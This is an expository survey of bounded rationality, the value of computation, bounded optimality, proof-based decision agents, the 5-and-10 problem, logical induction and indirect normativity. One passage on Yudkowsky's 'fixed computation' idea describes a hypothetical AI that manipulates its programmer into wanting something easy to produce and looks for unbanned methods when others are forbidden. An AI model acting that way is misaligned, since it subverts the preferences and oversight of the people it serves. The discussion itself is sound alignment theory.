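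Morton thinks Pollock has not shown that this is the best compromise. A method may use an agent's resources inefficiently even if each of its parts uses them efficiently. For example, an agent might calculate every small plan carefully while following an overall plan that a little more thought would have shown to be disastrous. Morton adds that people make mistakes, and a method that needs less memory and computing power may be harder to follow correctly. People might therefore do better with a simpler method, even if it would be worse if followed perfectly.

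### What the argument refutes

Pollock's argument refutes the rule that an agent should adopt a plan only if no competitor has a higher expected value. He presents it as a refutation of standard decision theory and of its usual extension to plans, but expected value ranks the plans in his example correctly. Delivering to office 2 and recharging is better than delivering to office 1 and doing nothing else. However, the robot can still recharge after adopting the plan for office 1, so it is not choosing between those two futures.

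Planning researchers normally take the expected value of a plan to be the expected value of carrying it out, as Pollock (2003) notes in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*. One could instead evaluate the decision to adopt the plan, taking into account what else the agent will probably do. Mullen (2018) gives this approach some support, arguing that a person's options are typically decisions they are certain they can make.

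Suppose there is a probability *q* that the robot will recharge if it adopts only the plan for office 1, and that it will certainly carry out the plan for office 2 and recharging if it adopts that one. Recharging is again worth 3 after either delivery. Adopting the office 1 plan is better when

$$10 + 3q > 12,$$

or when *q* is above 2/3. The order now depends on what the robot is likely to do, and adding errands to the description of a plan changes nothing unless it changes what the robot will do. The difficulty is that the robot has to predict its own later planning, which may be as hard as doing the planning now.

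A master plan gives the robot a rough substitute for this prediction, because it includes what the robot already intends to do. But it leaves out whatever the robot will think of later, so Pollock's argument applies to master plans too. A master plan that contains only the trip to office 1 is worth 10, and one that contains the trip to office 2 and recharging is worth 12. Pollock says the second is better because it has the higher expected value. But if the robot would have recharged anyway, it does better with the first. A master plan's value is therefore best understood as an estimate of how well things will go if the agent adopts it.

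Expected value can rank any two plans even if every plan has a better one above it, just as whole numbers are ordered although there is no largest one. The criterion therefore still works if there is no best plan, but the instruction to choose the best plan can't be followed.

Pollock's argument shows that the question of which of two limited plans is better may be incomplete. Without knowing where the charger is and whether the robot will use it, nobody can say which delivery is better, and more computing power would not help. Expected value can rank the two deliveries once someone supplies the rest of the robot's plans, or probabilities for them. His point about the planning horizon challenges the criterion more directly. If the stakes grow faster than the agent's chance of survival falls, two complete policies may have no well-defined expected values to compare.

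## How much computing should go into a comparison before acting?

The repair robot that installed the slightly worse tube was right not to compare the two if the expected gain from comparing them didn't justify the resources required. In general, an agent has to judge whether the likely benefit of further computing justifies the resources it would use. That judgment also takes computing, which has been a problem for every attempt to say how much thought a decision deserves.

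### Good enough

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* distinguishes two meanings of "rational behaviour". Behaviour is *substantively* rational if it suits the agent's goals, given the circumstances, and *procedurally* rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Economists have mostly studied the first and psychologists the second.

Someone who wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein and vitamins has a problem with a definite answer, and a standard algorithm finds it. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities also has a problem with a definite answer, but there are about 6 × 10^16 routes to check. Simon argues that there is no point in prescribing the best route if no procedure can find it with acceptable effort. A theory of rationality for such problems should instead describe efficient ways to find good routes. (Programs have since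 found the shortest tour through tens of thousands of cities in some cases, but no known method is fast in every case.)

Simon describes two ways to make a problem manageable. One is to simplify it until a program can find the best answer. He and his colleagues did this to decide how much factories should produce each month. They approximated the real costs with a quadratic function, which made the best decision quick to compute, and hoped that this decision would also be good in the real factory. The other way is to keep the details and accept a satisfactory answer. Expert chess players seldom examine as many as 100 branches before a move. They stop when they find a move that meets their standard, which they adjust as they learn more about the position.

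Simon regards both as satisficing. This raises the question of where to set the threshold, and sometimes there is an exact answer. Suppose a buyer is looking at used cars, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, and each viewing costs 2. She can always go back to the best car so far. If that car is worth r, one more viewing improves on it by an average of

$$\int_r^{100} \frac{x-r}{100}\,dx = \frac{(100-r)^2}{200},$$

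which equals 2 when r is 80. She should therefore buy the first car worth at least 80. This rule is satisficing, but it also maximises her expected gain after costs. If a viewing cost only 0.5, the threshold would be 90.

To set a good threshold, the buyer needs accurate figures for how the cars vary and what a viewing costs. Simon accepts that satisficing can be described as optimising while taking the effort of computation into account, but he thinks this description hides a shift from characterising the best solution to devising workable procedures for finding a reasonable one.

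### What one more calculation is worth

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility while ignoring the time and effort that thinking takes, from "type II" rationality, which takes them into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later applied the idea to single steps of reasoning. They defined the *value of computation* as how much one more computation is expected to improve the agent's choice, minus the loss from the time it takes.

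Suppose plan A is worth 10. The agent's estimate for plan B is 9, because B is worth either 13 or 5 with equal chance, and a calculation costing 0.2 would reveal which. Without the calculation, the agent takes A and gets 10. With it, the agent switches to B if B turns out to be worth 13 and otherwise keeps A. The value of the computation is

$$0.5 \times (13-10) + 0.5 \times 0 - 0.2 = 1.3,$$

so the agent should do the calculation.

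Now suppose B is worth either 9.5 or 8.5. The estimate is still 9 and the calculation still uses up 0.2 of value, but A is better either way. The calculation cannot change the choice, so its net value is −0.2. More generally, if B is worth 9 + s or 9 − s with equal chance, the calculation is worth doing only if s is above 1.4. To decide whether to keep thinking, the agent therefore needs to know how far off its estimate might be, as well as the estimate itself.

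Further computing may not be worthwhile even when the estimates for two plans are equal. If plan A is worth 10 and plan B is equally likely to be worth 9.9 or 10.1, finding out which would gain the agent 0.05 on average but use computing worth 0.2, so the agent would do better to toss a coin.

In these examples, the agent assigns probabilities to the result of a calculation it has not done. An agent without logical uncertainty would gain nothing from calculating, so any theory that assigns positive value to computation must represent that uncertainty.

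Most calculations also leave some doubt. Suppose a quick check indicates whether B is worth 13 or 5, but is right only 60% of the time. If the result is 13, the agent's estimate for B rises to 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 5 = 9.8, which is still below 10. The check gives the agent information but cannot change its choice, so it isn't worth running by itself.

Two such checks can be worth running if they use little computing. Suppose each check reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05 and their errors are independent. If both return 13, the estimate for B rises to about 10.5 and the agent switches to B. The agent switches correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18, gaining 3, and wrongly with probability 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08, losing 5. The average gain is 0.18 × 3 − 0.08 × 5 = 0.14. The agent can skip the second check if the first returns 5, so the checks subtract 0.075 on average, leaving a net gain of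 0.065.

An agent that considers only one check at a time would see that the first loses 0.05 and stop. To avoid this mistake, it has to evaluate whole sequences of computations, and the number of sequences grows quickly. Choosing what to compute is then itself a planning problem.

### Deciding how to decide

Critics of act utilitarianism described a regress in which an agent has to calculate whether to calculate. The value of computation can be used to quantify this regress.

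Suppose half of an agent's comparisons are like the one where B is worth 13 or 5, half are like the one where B is worth 9.5 or 8.5, and the agent can't tell at first which kind it faces. If it always does the calculation, it gains an average of 0.5 × 1.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 per comparison. If it could identify the kind first and calculate only when that produces a net gain, it would average 0.65, minus the value lost by identifying the kind. Identifying the kind is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.1 per comparison.

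The agent may not know whether it lowers the payoff by less than 0.1, and could think about that too. But this further thought could gain at most 0.1 per comparison, while the original calculation gained 1.3 in a case where it was useful. An agent that always calculates, without asking whether it should, loses at most 0.1. The agent in this example therefore has good reason to stop early, though it needs some idea of these figures to know that. In general, the possible gain is not guaranteed to shrink at every level.

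Economists have the same problem when their models account for the time and effort of deliberation. John Conlisk argued that models should do this, since deliberation uses scarce resources like any other activity, but he recognised that it leads to the same regress. A modeller can stop at some level and assume a simple rule there, but nothing in the model justifies the choice of level. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that, under certain assumptions, one can represent the whole infinite series of choices about how to decide as a single choice that is optimal from the agent's own point of view. This removes the worry that optimal deliberation is incoherent, but it does not give a bounded agent a way to find the optimum.

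### Judging programs instead of choices

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that the difficulty comes from trying to optimise each decision separately. They distinguish four standards for an agent:

- *Perfect rationality*: at every moment, the agent does whatever maximises its expected utility given its information. Since choosing takes time, no real agent achieves this outside trivial environments.
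- *Calculative rationality*: the agent eventually reaches the choice that would have been right when it began deliberating. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.
- *Metalevel rationality*: for each decision, the agent performs the best possible combination of computations and action. This is how they interpret Good's type II rationality. Finding that combination is often harder than the original problem.
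- *Bounded optimality*: the agent runs the program that gives the best results on its hardware.

The first and last standards differ in what they allow the agent to be. Let M be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run. At each step, the machine takes in an observation and outputs an action, which may be to do nothing while it goes on calculating. The designer has a set of possible environments, $\mathbf{E}$, with a probability p(E) for each. Running program l on M in environment E produces a whole history of events, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest average:

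$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(l, M, E).$$

Perfect rationality also maximises an average of this kind, but it chooses from every possible rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program on M could follow in time. Russell and Subramanian call a rule *feasible* if some program on M produces each action when it is due. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires the right output eventually. For example, a chess program that searched to the end of the game before every move would compute perfect moves but run out of time.

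A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but since the number is finite, at least one has the best average result under tournament rules. Such a program is bounded-optimal, and the machine can run it. It need not contain a utility function or calculate expected utilities, and it might consist largely of rules of thumb. The utility function is part of the designer's problem of choosing a program.

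Which program is bounded-optimal depends heavily on the choice of environments. Suppose the only environment is the choice between the two bets on the 10^100th digit of π. One program immediately takes A and another immediately takes B. Whichever takes the winning bet is bounded-optimal, because it gets the best possible result in almost no time, but nobody knows which program that is. If the program must instead bet on digits from millions of remote positions and is too small to store them, betting against 7 every time will do well. Even then, some program may do slightly better because it happens to contain a few correct answers. By this standard, a program is good if it performs well, even if nobody could have had a reason to choose it.

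### A quick answer first

Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program for a simple kind of agent. The agent has a set of procedures, each with a known running time and quality. A procedure's quality is the average payoff from acting on its answer. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out, the agent acts on the best answer it has so far.

Suppose a quick comparison of two plans takes 1 second and has quality 0.5, while a thorough one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.9. The best program depends on how time matters:

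- If there is a known deadline of 8 seconds, the agent should run only the thorough comparison.
- If each second costs 0.05, the thorough comparison is worth 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 and the quick one 0.45. If each second costs 0.15, the figures are 0.15 and 0.35, so the quick one is better.
- If the deadline could come at any time in the next 10 seconds, either comparison alone is worth 0.45. Running the quick one first and then the thorough one is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61.

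An agent that runs a one-second procedure and then a five-second one has no answer for the first second, the quick answer for the next five, and the thorough answer after that. Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is always enough when the deadline is known or the loss from any given delay is fixed. Running procedures in sequence can be better only when the deadline is uncertain.

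They tested this in a simulation of a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The deadline for each letter is the arrival of the next one, which varies. If the machine has no reading by then, it rejects the letter. They assumed that a neural network that runs for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability

$$1 - e^{-0.9t},$$

which is about 59% for one second and 99% for five. There were 40 networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds.

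An optimal program can always run its networks in order of increasing quality, but that still leaves 2^40, or about 10^12, possible sequences. Their algorithm finds the best one in roughly a million steps by building longer sequences from the best shorter ones. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better than the single network on the same hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence gained mainly by rejecting fewer of them. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

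The gain came from choosing the program once, before any letters arrived, so the sorter didn't have to calculate how long to spend on each one. This worked because the letters were similar enough for one program to suit them all, and because Russell and Subramanian supplied the accuracy of every network and the pattern of arrivals.

### Finding the best program

Bounded optimality ranks programs instead of plans, but it may be just as hard to apply. Nobody can test every program that fits in 8 megabytes, and Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a wider range of programs than they consider. They also report John Binder's result that, even with a stock of known procedures, any algorithm may need to look up exponentially many values of the deadline's probability distribution in the worst case.

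The designer therefore faces the same regress, but the effort is easier to justify there. Suppose finding a better program takes effort equivalent to 1,000 units of utility and improves each decision by 0.1 units. The gains match the effort after 10,000 decisions. A mail sorter handling six letters a minute makes that many in about 28 hours. Someone who faces one unusual choice between two large plans can't spread the effort over many decisions, unless the same way of deciding will also be useful elsewhere.

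The designer can also settle for a program close to the best. Russell and Subramanian show how much an agent can lose at most if it has to learn its procedures from experience. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is within δ of the truth, the program the agent builds is at most ε + 2δ worse than the best. The error δ counts twice because the agent may overrate the program it chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen.

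A weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, accepts a program if a faster computer would make up for its faults. On a machine faster by some fixed factor, the program must do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough.

This standard leads to a practical method for an agent that does not know how long it has. The agent first runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8, 16 and so on. If something interrupts it after 60 seconds, it has spent 31 seconds on the first five programs and is partway through the 32-second one, so it can act on the answer from the 16-second program. The longest program it has finished always ran for more than a quarter of the total time. On a machine four times as fast, the agent would therefore do at least as well as one that knew the deadline in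 advance and ran on the original machine.

An agent with a deadline can stop when the deadline arrives. If delay instead reduces the utility of its answer at a steady rate, the agent needs a rule for stopping. Russell and Subramanian let it stop when its answer reaches an *aspiration level*, set at the quality that the best program for that rate would achieve. This is Simon's threshold with an exact value, but calculating that value requires knowing how well the best program performs.

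### Do people think for the right length of time?

Psychologists have used the same ideas to study people. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018) describes *resource-rational analysis*, in which researchers assume that people make rational use of limited mental resources and then derive which strategies they should use. This lets researchers predict how people think as well as what they choose.

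*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) applies Good's type II rationality to whole planning strategies. Its model treats planning as a series of mental operations that gradually build a decision tree of possible actions and their consequences. The best planning strategy maximises the expected utility of the resulting plan minus a penalty for each operation used to make it.

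A person's final choice reveals little about how they reached it, because many strategies lead to the same plan. Callaway and colleagues therefore used mouse tracking to follow people's planning as it happened. People changed their strategies to suit the problem, and their planning broadly matched the model of optimal planning. No single heuristic, such as always looking a fixed number of steps ahead, could account for all of their planning. But people departed systematically from the model, which the researchers think may reflect mental limits that the model leaves out.

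The 2018 paper reports two earlier experiments. In the first, a resource-rational strategy predicted how people planned more accurately than previous models did. In the second, it also accounted for how they adapted when the structure of the problem changed. The second result is stronger evidence because a researcher who can freely choose the penalty for a mental operation can make many strategies look optimal in one setting. It is harder to make the same penalties explain how people change their strategies between settings. Similarly, adding a new mental limit for each departure that Callaway and colleagues found would make the model fit better without showing that people use their resources well.

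Simon describes an experiment in which the effort of computing does not explain people's mistakes so easily. People see a random sequence of two symbols, 70% of one and 30% of the other, and earn rewards for predicting the next symbol correctly. Always predicting the more common symbol would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists. Most people look for a pattern and predict each symbol about as often as it appears, so they are right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

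Always predicting the more common symbol is more accurate and takes less thought, so a shortage of mental resources cannot by itself explain why people fail to do it. Bounded optimality suggests another explanation because it is a standard for how well a way of thinking works across all the environments a person is likely to meet. If most sequences outside the laboratory have patterns, a habit of looking for them could be worth the effort on average, even though it does badly on random sequences. To test this, researchers would have to measure how often such patterns occur in everyday life and how much people gain by finding them.

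## How can an agent pursue a value it can define but not compute?

Russell and Subramanian assume that a designer can assign a utility to every history of events and only has to find a good program. Sometimes the designer can define the utility exactly but cannot compute it, as with the payoff of a bet on a remote digit of π. The agent must then act on the definition without evaluating it. Researchers have mostly tried searching for proofs about the value and assigning probabilities to statements nobody has proved yet.

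### Two calculators

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, starts with an AI whose programmer has told it to do what he wants. Suppose its utility is 20 if he weakly wants X and has 20 units of X, and 60 if he strongly wants Y and has 30 units of Y. If X is hard to make and Y, such as iron atoms, is easy, the AI does best by making the programmer strongly want Y and then producing a lot of it. Telling the AI not to change him doesn't work, because even talking to people changes them. If the programmer bans particular methods, the AI has a reason to look for others.

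Yudkowsky, who works on AI alignment, compares this with two calculators on which someone presses 2, + and 3. The first is built to answer "What is 2 + 3?", so only 5 is correct. The second is built to answer "What does this calculator show when someone presses 2, + and 3?", so whatever it shows is correct. The AI in the example is like the second calculator, but Yudkowsky thinks human values are like the first. When people wonder what they should do, they are asking a fixed question about how to keep their friends from getting hurt, how everyone could have more fun, and a thousand other things. Nobody can write out the whole question or give the whole answer, but changing people so that they would answer differently does not change which answer is right.

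The answer to a moral problem can be fixed before anyone works it out, just as a digit of π is. A person who changes her mind after thinking about the problem may therefore have discovered what her values already implied.

The comparison with a calculator is less convincing about what determines which question a person is trying to answer. If a calculator shows 6 for 2 + 3, we call it broken because its makers meant it to add. Nobody made people to a specification like that. Suppose Bob would settle on either of two moral views depending on the order in which he heard the arguments, and no further argument would then change his mind. The facts about his brain may not determine which view answers his question and which is a miscalculation. If they don't, his values leave some plans unranked, and more computation would not rank them.

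### An exact definition that nobody sees completely

In 2010, Vladimir Nesov, who studies decision theory, proposed a more formal version of this idea in a discussion with Wei Dai. He argued that people should not build a powerful AI to pursue human values until they have an exact and complete definition of preference. Even then, neither they nor the AI would ever see the whole preference, because working out what the definition implies could take forever. The only uncertainty about the preference would be logical. Fixing the definition is meant to stop the preference from drifting, so that the AI keeps working on the same problem.

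Nesov suggested that the definition should rank the agent's possible policies. He called this ordering *syntactic preference* because it refers only to the inputs and outputs of the agent's program. A definition that ranked physical worlds might stop making sense when physicists revised their account of what the world is made of. Nobody could list all the policies, so the ordering would have to come from a compact definition. The agent would find better policies the longer it computed.

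Dai originated *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility instead of choosing each action separately. He objected that his preferences seemed to depend on the ultimate nature of reality. He was inclined to think that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, but he had not worked out exactly what that meant, and he asked how anyone could extract his preferences before he had. Nesov replied that the definition only had to specify how Dai would try to find out, and the AI could then continue the inquiry.

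Dai's more difficult objection was that people make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on their limited computing power and faults in their brains as well as their preferences. Suppose a woman bets that the 10^100th digit of π is not 7, and it is 7. Someone who sees only her behaviour cannot tell whether she wanted to win but did not know the digit, or did not care about winning. If the definition copied her policy, it would treat the losing bet as what she wanted.

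Nesov agreed that a person's policy may not be enough to define their preference, and that one might have to look at how the brain produces the behaviour. On faults, he replied that people care about the world, which includes the hardware an agent runs on, so an AI with the right preference would take care of its own hardware without a special instruction. This explains how the AI would treat its own faults once it had the definition, but not which of the woman's dispositions the definition should leave out. Nesov said he had only vague ideas about how to extract a preference from a person.

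Dai also asked why people couldn't write their values down by hand. Someone with all the usual human values might still give up everything else they value for a universe full of pleasure, and then a short definition would be enough. Nesov thought human values were too complicated to write down, and that nobody could know whether a simplified version was acceptable. Neither had a method that worked, so Nesov's proposal describes the form an exact preference could take without providing one. Researchers can still study how an agent would act if it had such a definition.

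### Acting on proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes an agent that can act without running the program that defines its utility. The agent is a program inside a larger *world program*, which calculates what happens and outputs a utility. The agent has the source code of both. As Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, points out, the world program takes no inputs, so its code already determines the utility. It also determines what the agent will do, but the agent has not worked out either of these facts. It proceeds as follows:

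1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent does *a*, the utility is *u*".
2. When the search ends, it picks the statement with the highest *u*.
3. It does the action named in that statement.

Slepnev applies this to Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A second contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take the second box or both. The world program runs the agent's code once to make the prediction and once to determine what the agent takes. The agent can prove that it will get $1,000,000 if it takes only the second box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes only the second.

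The same method can compare two plans whose values an agent cannot feasibly compute. Suppose the utility is d + 3 under plan A and d + 5 under plan B, where d is the result of a calculation that would not finish before the universe ends. An agent that can also search for proofs about differences in utility could prove in a few lines that B is better by 2, without computing d.

The agent takes only one action, so all its proven statements about other actions have a false condition. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so these statements are true whatever utilities they mention. The statement about the chosen action gives the real utility, because the agent makes its condition true by taking that action.

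### The 5-and-10 problem

Nesov noticed that false conditions can also cause problems. Suppose an agent still has time to search when it proves that it will take action 2. It can then prove that if it takes action 1, it will get a utility of 100,000, or any other number, because the condition is false. It can prove this even if action 1 would really give 1,000. The agent then takes action 1, which contradicts its earlier proof. This cannot happen if the agent's formal system is consistent, so an agent that looks through all its proofs and picks the action with the highest proven utility cannot prove what it will do while it still has time to act on the proof.

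An agent that stops at the first proof it finds for each action can fail without any contradiction. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives an example in which the agent can take either $5 or $10. The argument uses Löb's theorem. If a formal system strong enough to do arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here, P is "the agent takes the $5".

- Suppose P is provable. Then one can also prove that the agent does not take the 10.
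- One can therefore prove "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0", because the condition is false.
- If the agent finds this proof before it finds the proof that taking the 10 gives 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
- So if P is provable, P is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent therefore takes the 5. Everything it has proved is true, including the statement that it gets 0 if it takes the 10. The argument works only if the agent knows enough about the order in which it finds proofs. If it worked for every order, the same argument with the 5 and the 10 swapped would prove that the agent takes the 10.

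In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) constructs an agent that checks proofs supplied by another program. The program gives it a valid proof that the 5 is the best choice, and the agent takes the 5. Slepnev thinks this could also happen by accident. If a long calculation has to finish before the 10 is paid out, an ordinary proof that the 10 is better has to follow the calculation, but the misleading proof can skip it and may be much shorter. A programmer trying to save time might make the agent start with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs, and the agent could then take the 5.

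A limit on proof length does not by itself prevent this kind of reasoning, so the problem may also affect agents with limited time. Löb's theorem sets no such limit, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

### Playing chicken

Nesov's repair has the agent check, before it looks for utilities, whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. A system that proves only true statements can never prove that the agent won't take an action, because the agent would then take it and make the statement false. Nesov and Slepnev call this "playing chicken with the universe".

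Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, shows that the rule works in Newcomb's problem. He gives the agent an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a statement is provable. Suppose the system proved that taking one box gives 42. It also proves that taking one box gives 1,000,000, and the two results together would imply that the agent does not take one box. The rule would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved something false.

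Benson-Tilsen shows that agents of this simple kind can get the same protection by checking whether each action leads to the best possible outcome before checking any worse outcome. If the system could prove that the agent does not take the 10, it could also prove that taking the 10 leads to the best possible outcome. The agent would find that second proof first and take the 10, contradicting what the system had proved. He also proves that no other search order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are.

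Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with this, because the agent deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. No real computer can have the oracle. A real agent can search only proofs up to a fixed length, but Slepnev objects that the decision problem does not determine what that length should be.

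Checking the best outcome first can also fail when the payoffs depend on what is provable. Suppose B always pays 5. A pays 10, unless the agent's formal system can prove that the agent won't take A, in which case A pays 0. If the system proves only true statements, an agent that takes A gets 10, so A is better. But to choose A, the agent would first have to prove that taking A pays 10. This amounts to proving that if "the agent won't take A" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system would then also prove that the agent won't take A, which would be false, because the agent would take A. So a system that proves only true statements can't prove that taking A pays 10, and the agent takes B.

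Someone outside the problem who trusts the system can see that A is better. The agent cannot use that reasoning, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, as Gödel showed. So even an agent with unlimited time to search for proofs can choose the lower-ranked plan.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

An agent that searches for proofs about the two bets on the 10^100th digit of π finds nothing useful within a minute. It needs probabilities for statements it has not proved, and standard probability theory does not provide them.

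*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an approach in which the agent considers every way of labelling statements true or false, and discards a labelling as soon as it leads to a contradiction. The agent must also choose a starting probability for each labelling. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined starting probabilities with several attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate them.

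Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced a different method, *logical induction*, in 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A ticket for a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 0.10 corresponds to a probability of 10%. Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements, and the market sets new prices. The traders are programs that buy and sell tickets, and their running time on day *n* can grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

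A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of true or false to the open statements that is consistent with the statements proven so far. A *logical inductor* is a computable series of prices that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the market keeps pricing tickets on statements like "this digit of π is 7" at 0.20, for a series of remote digits, and about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader that sells these tickets receives 0.20 for each and pays out 0.10 on average, so after 10,000 tickets it is about 1,000 dollars ahead. If it keeps its open bets small compared with its winnings, its losses stay limited while its gains keep growing. A logical inductor therefore has to stop pricing the tickets at 0.20. If no efficient trader can find a pattern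 in the digits, its prices approach 0.10.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. On day *n* it takes the first *n* traders on a list of all permitted traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined orders could gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, however the open statements turn out. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change. The possible gains over all days add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1 dollar. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined orders would gain more than that, so none can.

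### What is guaranteed, and when

Over time, the price of every statement approaches a fixed limit. The limit is 1 if the statement is provable, 0 if its negation is provable, and strictly between 0 and 1 if neither is. These limits obey the laws of probability. The price of "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" approaches either 0 or 1, because a long enough calculation would prove or disprove the statement.

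A logical inductor can also learn to recognise truths before anyone proves them. If a program can quickly write out a series of provable statements, one for each day, then the probability the inductor gives each statement on its day approaches 1 as the days go by, even if the proofs are far too long to finish in time. Suppose an agent that uses a logical inductor faces a new pair of plans every day, and a quick rule always picks the better one, although proving each choice right takes years. The agent will come to trust the rule long before it has the proofs.

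None of this guarantees anything by a particular date. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices for the first million days are replaced with arbitrary numbers. A trader might make a large profit during those days, but the profit is limited, and the definition only rules out profits that grow without limit. An agent choosing between two plans on day 1,000 therefore can't conclude from the definition that its estimate is any good. Garrabrant's algorithm produces definite prices on day 1,000, but it is far too slow to use in practice.

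For the two bets on π, an agent can reach the sensible estimate with much less computation by treating the digit as random, as Yuan does. Logical induction helps explain why this estimate is sensible, because an agent whose prices stayed away from 10% over many such digits would lose money without limit, but it does not show that 10% is the right price for this digit today.

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied how to estimate single quantities, starting from the common mathematical shortcut of treating two things as independent until someone finds a connection. If each of two tests in a program accepts half of all inputs, a first estimate is that both accept a quarter of them. If someone notices that they check the same digit of the input, the estimate rises to a half. An estimator that worked this way could compare two particular plans today and update the comparison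 as new arguments came in. Christiano and colleagues listed conditions for such an estimator but found that no existing method met them all. They left open whether any method could accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting misleading ones.

### Probabilities for actions the agent does not take

Assigning probabilities does not remove the 5-and-10 problem. A comment on Slepnev's first post describes a world where action 1 gives 1,000 and action 2 gives 5. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and to "if I take action 2, I get 5". It takes action 2, and both statements are then true, so checking whether the agent's beliefs were true would not reveal the fault.

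A market has the same difficulty. It can offer bets on what action 1 would yield and cancel them if the agent does something else. If the agent never takes action 1, every such bet is cancelled, so no trader profits from correcting the price. Benson-Tilsen considers a version of the chicken rule in which the agent immediately takes any action that has probability 0. But in one of the main frameworks for such probabilities, this may only make the probability infinitely small instead of zero.

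Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed another approach in 2023 for agents that face repeated decisions, including bets on digits of π. In their theory, a *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each decision and promises a specific reward. Roughly, a rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. In the 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the 10 and promises a reward of 10. The agent receives that reward when it tests the hypothesis, so it learns to take the 10. Such agents also learn to value bets on unpredictable digits at their average payoff.

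These guarantees again hold only in the long run, and only if the agent can try options it currently thinks are worse. An agent that can take the 10 tomorrow loses little by taking the 5 today. But if it must make one irreversible choice between two large plans, it cannot test the one it rejects.

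## Can idealised human judgement be the criterion, and can it be approximated?

Nesov wanted an exact definition of human preference but had only vague ideas about how to extract one from a person. One answer is to define the better plan as the one a person would pick after thinking for as long as they liked, with every resource they asked for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Nobody can put a person in those conditions, so an agent with this criterion also needs a way to estimate what the person would conclude.

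### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the approach precise enough to write down as mathematics. He defines a hypothetical process with three parts:

- *A person.* A brute-force search looks for a model of a brain that explains a large set of scans of one real person.
- *A computer.* The modelled person can use an idealised computer with unlimited speed and memory.
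- *A number.* When the person has finished thinking, they output a number, which is the AI's utility.

The person could first create pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, such as copies of themselves or people from a simulated Earth, and then spend centuries working out what is good.

Although the definition gives a single number, the AI can use it to rank two plans by comparing the numbers that would result if it adopted each. The number can depend on the AI's choice because the simulated person, with unlimited computing power, can simulate our world, including the AI, and choose the number according to how well things go there. Slepnev's world program is similar in that its result depends on what the agent does, although it takes no inputs.

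*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". Each defines a number exactly, but as with the remote digit of π, a program would take too long to compute it.

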